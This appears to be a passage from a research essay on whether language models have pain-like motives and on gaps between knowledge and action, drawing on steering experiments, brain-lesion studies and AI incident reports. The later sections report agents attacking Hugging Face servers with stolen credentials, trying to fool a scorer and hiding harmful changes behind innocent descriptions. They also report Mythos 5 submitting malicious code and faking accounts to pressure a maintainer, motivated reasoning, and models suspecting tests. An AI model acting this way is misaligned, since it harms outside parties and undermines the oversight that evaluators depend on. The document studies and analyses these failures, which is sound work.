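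Ferrara then trained models to report the injected state, using conversations whose text was the same whatever he injected. The models identified the state correctly in every test on new tasks, but this ability did not extend far beyond the states used in training. One Qwen model had learned to report pain and five other states. When he injected sadness, which was new to it, the model reported pain every time. It had learned names for particular patterns and showed little sign of a general ability to describe its own state.

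Models are sometimes better at identifying states other than pain. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave two Qwen3 models 40 steering directions as tools and asked them to pick the active one from ten options. When the models could look back at the steered activity, the smaller one scored 8 percentage points higher and the larger one 14. Ferrara also found faint traces of joy, calm and some topics in the probabilities that Qwen models gave to possible answers, but none of pain.

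Besides failing to describe a state it is in, a model can describe one it isn't in. This also happened in the AISI experiment, which the researchers ran in a few days during a hackathon. When a tool secretly did nothing, the models often wrote as if it had affected them, much as a person might describe being drunk.

### Which roles of pain the models show

Berg and Kaiser offered OLMo-2-32B a way out of a negative state. They told the model that they would make an "adjustment" to its internal workings but didn't say what the adjustment did. After the model wrote a few replies with and without the adjustment, they gave it one tool that applied the adjustment and another that removed it. They used a general direction for unpleasant states instead of the pain direction.

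The model removed the strongest negative steering on 35% of turns and steering of half that strength on 21%. It removed random directions on about 7% of turns and positive steering on 4–5%. In one turn, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and also used the removal tool. It seldom applied positive steering to itself, doing so in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when the researchers had imposed no steering.

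This resembles relief-seeking much more than the button task does. But negative steering also makes a model's replies gloomier, and the gloomy text alone could have prompted the model to use the tool. Researchers could test this by showing an unsteered model the same replies and measuring how often it uses the tool.

The difference between the two directions is not just a result of the test. Tagliabue and colleagues found that OLMo-2-32B used the removal tool on only 2–5% of turns under the pain direction, compared with 7–9% under random directions.

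The two directions also differ when researchers reverse the question. When Berg and Kaiser asked the models which "zone" they would rather avoid, the effect of steering reversed in every model that had shown an effect on the original question, as it should if steering had made a zone more or less attractive. In the button task, the steered model gave the same answer to opposite questions. This may be because steering was still on when the model chose, whereas in the zone experiment it was already off.

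| Role of pain | Pain direction | Direction for unpleasant states in general |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to harm to oneself | Partly met, depending on the layer and the comparison | Untested |
| Avoiding what is linked to the state | Untested | Met in five of seven models, in their choice of zone |
| Seeking relief | Unmet | Met in the one model tested, unless its gloomy replies explain the result |
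| Trading relief against costs | Unmet, since harmful choices did not depend on relief | Untested, since removal was free |
| Learning by trial which action brings relief | Unmet so far, but the tests were difficult | Untested, since the prompt explained the tool |
| Taking more of a remedy when the state is stronger | Unmet | Met in the one model tested |
| Disrupting other behaviour | Met for harmful choices, but factual recall was unaffected | Untested |
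| Reporting the state | Unmet without special training | Unclear, since models may have learned to deny having feelings |

The tests of learning were difficult because the buttons had no descriptions, and the only feedback after each press was the word "Done". A model could learn what a button did only by detecting a change in its own state, while the earlier, steered part of the conversation still influenced it. This signal is less clear than the one an animal gets from taking a painkiller.

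The AISI experiment came closer to showing self-medication, and it did so without first injecting an unpleasant state into the model. The smaller Qwen model used the steering tools in up to 68% of runs when a simulated user kept rejecting its work, but never on ordinary tasks unless the researchers forced it to. However, the tools had names such as "focused" and "ego_death", and human writing contains many stories about people who turn to drugs under stress, so the model may have been imitating those stories.

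Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that their pain direction might correspond to the passive kind of pain, in which an animal stops trying to escape. This fits the models' statements about worthlessness and their reduced tendency to seek relief. However, a state unrelated to pain could also make a model less likely to seek relief, so testing the suggestion requires a prediction specific to passive pain. For example, animals can become passive after shocks they cannot escape, but not after equally strong shocks they can escape. If the same is true of models, a model that could switch off the pain direction early on should later use the relief button more than one that could not.

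### When mechanism, choice and report disagree

If a single state worked as pain does, a model's internal activity, choices and reports should usually agree. They don't agree for the pain direction, where the activity can distinguish pain from similar states, but the choices do not lead to relief and the reports do not mention pain. This is stronger evidence that the models represent pain than that they have a motive to end it.

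The missing reports are the weakest part of the case against such a motive. Before the fine-tuning against denials, Qwen2.5-32B gave the same answer in all 17,640 reports, that nothing had changed, whether or not Ferrara had injected anything, so those answers provide no evidence about its state. By contrast, if a patient says "it hurts" 90% of the time when injured and 10% of the time otherwise, that report makes the odds of an injury nine times higher.

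Training a model to report its state accurately would make its reports useful as measurements, but they would no longer be independent evidence of a motive. The reports of Ferrara's trained models matched their internal activity perfectly because he rewarded them for doing so, and he could have trained them to report a direction for bread in the same way. Agreement between reports and internal activity is more informative when nobody has trained the model to produce it.

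People's reports can also fail to match their other responses. Berg and Kaiser cite a 1995 study by Bechara and colleagues of patients with different kinds of brain damage. One patient, with damage to the amygdala, could say which colours had come before a loud horn but showed no bodily sign of expecting it. Another, with damage to the hippocampus, couldn't say which colours predicted the horn but showed the bodily response, so this patient had still learned something.

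Pollak, in *The age of neurotic AI is here*, calls introspection an illusion in both people and language models. That conclusion is too strong for people. As Berg and Kaiser note, people who report feeling bad about their situation are more likely to leave it later, so their reports help predict what they will do. Researchers have not yet shown that a model's reports of pain predict its behavior in this way.

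Choices deserve more weight than reports in deciding whether a model has something like pain, as they do with animals. A report can add support if it varies with the pain-like state and predicts what the model does next. Internal activity matters most when changing it also changes the model's choices in a way that fits such a state.

Tagliabue and colleagues took a step towards such a test by removing the pain direction from models while users insulted or dismissed them. The replies stayed essentially the same in 24 of the 25 models. But those models had shown no distress before the removal, so it had little to change, and the experiment gave them no choice to make.

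Researchers could repeat the experiment and let the model end the insults by doing a dull job. They would remove the pain direction in some copies of the model and a random direction in others, then compare how much work each copy did. They would also ask additional copies how the conversation was going.

If removing the pain direction reduced both the work the model would do to end the conversation and its complaints, one state would probably be contributing to both. If it reduced only the work, the model would have a motive that it did not report. If it reduced only the complaints, the direction would affect how the model described the conversation but not what it would do to end it. Researchers could test whether any such motive was simulated by repeating the experiment with the model writing as a character who enjoys being insulted.

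## Cases in which judgment and action come apart

People also sometimes act differently from how they say they should, and brain damage can widen the gap. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, can often explain how to behave and then behave differently. This area overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, where electrical stimulation changed monkeys' choices between juices.

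### Patients who know the rules

The best-known modern case is EVR, a patient whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant and a married father of two before surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. Afterwards his intelligence and memory remained above average, but according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he divorced twice in two years, drifted between jobs and went bankrupt after a risky venture with a disreputable partner. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, though he didn't lack information about the options. *Economic and social values in the brain* recounts that he discussed each one's seating plan and menu.

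Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how people should behave. They gave him hypothetical social problems and moral dilemmas and asked him to suggest solutions and predict consequences. He did about as well as healthy people, or better. But he only had to give answers, while in his own life he had to act on them.

EVR still had motives, since he remarried, took jobs and put money into a business. His case shows that a person can keep social knowledge while losing much of its influence on behaviour, but one patient can't show how often this happens. The separation is less clear in other cases. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such patients, reports that they may tell strangers inappropriate personal details without embarrassment, although they seem to retain their knowledge of facts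 and meanings. It also reports that they think of fewer effective solutions to real-life problems, especially social ones, so judgment may be part of the problem for some patients.

Patients' answers to moral questions can also be a poor guide to their decisions when money is at stake. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes patients who approved of pushing a man in front of a trolley to save others, which suggests a weak emotional response. Yet they rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people did, which suggests a strong one. The difference may arise because refusing an offer cost the patients money, while answering the trolley question had no consequences. But the tasks also differ in other ways, since the trolley question is about harm to a stranger and an unfair offer is an insult to the patient.

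### The gambling task

Bechara and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task to study such patients' decisions. Players draw cards from four decks. Each card wins $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D, but some cards also carry a loss. Ten cards from A or B win $1,000 and lose $1,250, while ten from C or D win $500 and lose only $250. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, but patients with ventromedial damage keep preferring the bad ones, according to *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

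In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues interrupted the game to ask players what they knew. Three of the six patients could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Healthy players often began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why, and they sweated slightly before drawing from them. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is that such bodily reactions, learned from past outcomes, help to guide choices. On this view, the three patients kept choosing the bad decks because they lacked the reaction that would have steered them away.

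Maia and McClelland (2004) thought the questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew. They asked healthy players to rate each deck, give reasons and estimate its average result, as *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains. Players who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so conscious knowledge might have guided them. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, defenders reply that bodily reactions don't have to be unconscious or to replace reasoning.

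The criticism weakens the evidence that healthy people make good choices before they know why. It does not explain why patients kept choosing decks they had called bad, since Maia and McClelland did not test patients.

The order of the cards may explain it. The first eight cards in deck B each win $100 and lose nothing, but the ninth loses $1,250. A player who comes to like the deck early then has to overcome that preference. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses appeared sooner, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy players. The patients may therefore have trouble abandoning an early preference, rather than trouble acting on knowledge in general.

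### Knowing and caring

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, draws a similar distinction for AI in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026). By his definitions, a system knows about a harm if it represents the harm internally, and cares about it if this knowledge changes its behaviour. The overtrained animals that kept pressing a lever for food they had learned to dislike are an example of knowing without caring.

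However, the definition of caring is too broad. A burglar who wears gloves because burglary is illegal has let that fact change his behaviour, but he doesn't care about the law in the usual sense. A better definition would be that a system cares about harm if knowing that an action is harmful makes the system less likely to do it. Testing this requires a comparison with a similar situation in which the action is harmless.

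### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives stronger evidence that the agents knew than that they did not care.

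Agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and METR found no agent that decided the attack was part of the task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative. These agents cared a little by both Zador's definition and the stricter one. Others behaved more like the burglar with gloves, giving harmful changes innocent-sounding descriptions.

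The incident cannot show how often such agents would attack. Zador mentions about 1,200 agents, of which roughly 700 joined in, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. The 1,200 were those that found a way to exchange messages, and METR selected its transcripts largely by looking for agents that had done so. The agents also recruited and encouraged one another, so the 700 decisions to join were not independent.

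The agents' behaviour also gives little reason to think that they lacked motives. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours, they found a forbidden way to get the answers, but they believed that a scorer would check their methods and fail them. Hundreds then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They were wrong, and submitting the answers would have been enough to pass. Their effort therefore seems to have depended on what they thought would earn a pass, as it would if they had a motive to pass. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because there was no comparison group that expected no check.

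One agent considered an experiment that might reveal more about the scorer, but abandoned the idea after estimating that the experiment had a less than 5% chance of helping and perhaps a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task. Other agents took such risks to help their peers, although some of them thought they had already spoiled their own chances.

METR had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labelers found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, in task solutions in 89, and in helping peers in 21. METR did not check these labels in detail, and the model that assigned them was one of the two involved in the incident. The reasons agents wrote down may also differ from their actual motives. What the agents wrote and did suggests that they usually gave avoiding harm less weight than passing the test, but not that they gave it no weight.

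### Replaying an attack with new facts

A second incident led to a more controlled test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent targeted real people or organisations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 such runs out of 43 for the company's model Claude Mythos 5. These rates come from one challenge, with internet access on and some safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

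In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's progress from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Some copies of the model then continued the task, while others answered questions about whether an attack would be allowed and whether it would hurt anyone.

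With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The true rate under this instruction could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%, which is still a clear drop.

This resembles an outcome devaluation test. Before acting, the model received new information that the attack's consequences would be worse. If avoiding harm to strangers had been a strong motive in this setting, attacks should have become less frequent. The model could stop when instructed to, so the attack was not a fixed response. At least in this task, Mythos 5 seems to have responded more to being told not to attack than to the harm an attack would cause.

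The questions helped check that the model could use the new information, but the copies that answered them were not the ones that attacked. A copy busy with the attack may never have considered that information, just as someone who knows that a shop closes on Sundays may still drive there on one. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. To find out whether the attacking copies "knew" in Zador's sense, researchers could train a probe to detect whether the model represents the maintainer as a real person, then apply it during the attack. They could also ask a copy about harm partway through an attack and then let it continue. If it stopped, the earlier copies had probably failed to consider the information.

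Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test, and the main reason it gave for not trying.

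| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

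GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same rate but gave different reasons. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are smaller, while Opus 5.5 would not. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so their low rates may not hold in situations they believe are real.

### A simulated target or pressure to finish

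Mythos 5 may have attacked because it believed that the maintainer was simulated. Shooting a character in a video game doesn't show indifference to murder. Cybersecurity tests often use simulated targets, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four separate incidents in which the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation when it was actually connected to the internet.

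The replays count against this explanation, because the model continued its attacks after it had information that led other copies to say a real person would be harmed. They don't rule it out, because the replays really were simulations and the model may have noticed. GPT-6 Astra noticed so often that the researchers left it out of the replays. In 89% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, it said that its tools were returning made-up results. Mythos 5 said this in fewer than 10% of its runs, and it described online services as real more often than as simulated.

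The model often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They interpret this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue.

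A strong expectation that tests use simulated targets could produce errors in the same direction. But it would not easily explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, despite having no new evidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the model about a maintainer it had no reason to attack. An expectation about tests should produce the same errors there, while motivated reasoning should produce fewer.

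Task pressure is the other main explanation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often had impossible tasks, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly run into difficulties with its own. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they had little information about it. Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5's reasoning was biased in the company's own earlier incident and found no single cause.

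Pressure to finish could come from a motive to succeed or from a trained rule to keep going. Researchers could distinguish the two by replaying the attack with a note saying that the organisers had cancelled the challenge and would ignore any result. A model with a motive to succeed should stop, while one that follows a rule to keep going may continue. The note should not forbid further work, because Mythos 5 has usually obeyed direct prohibitions.
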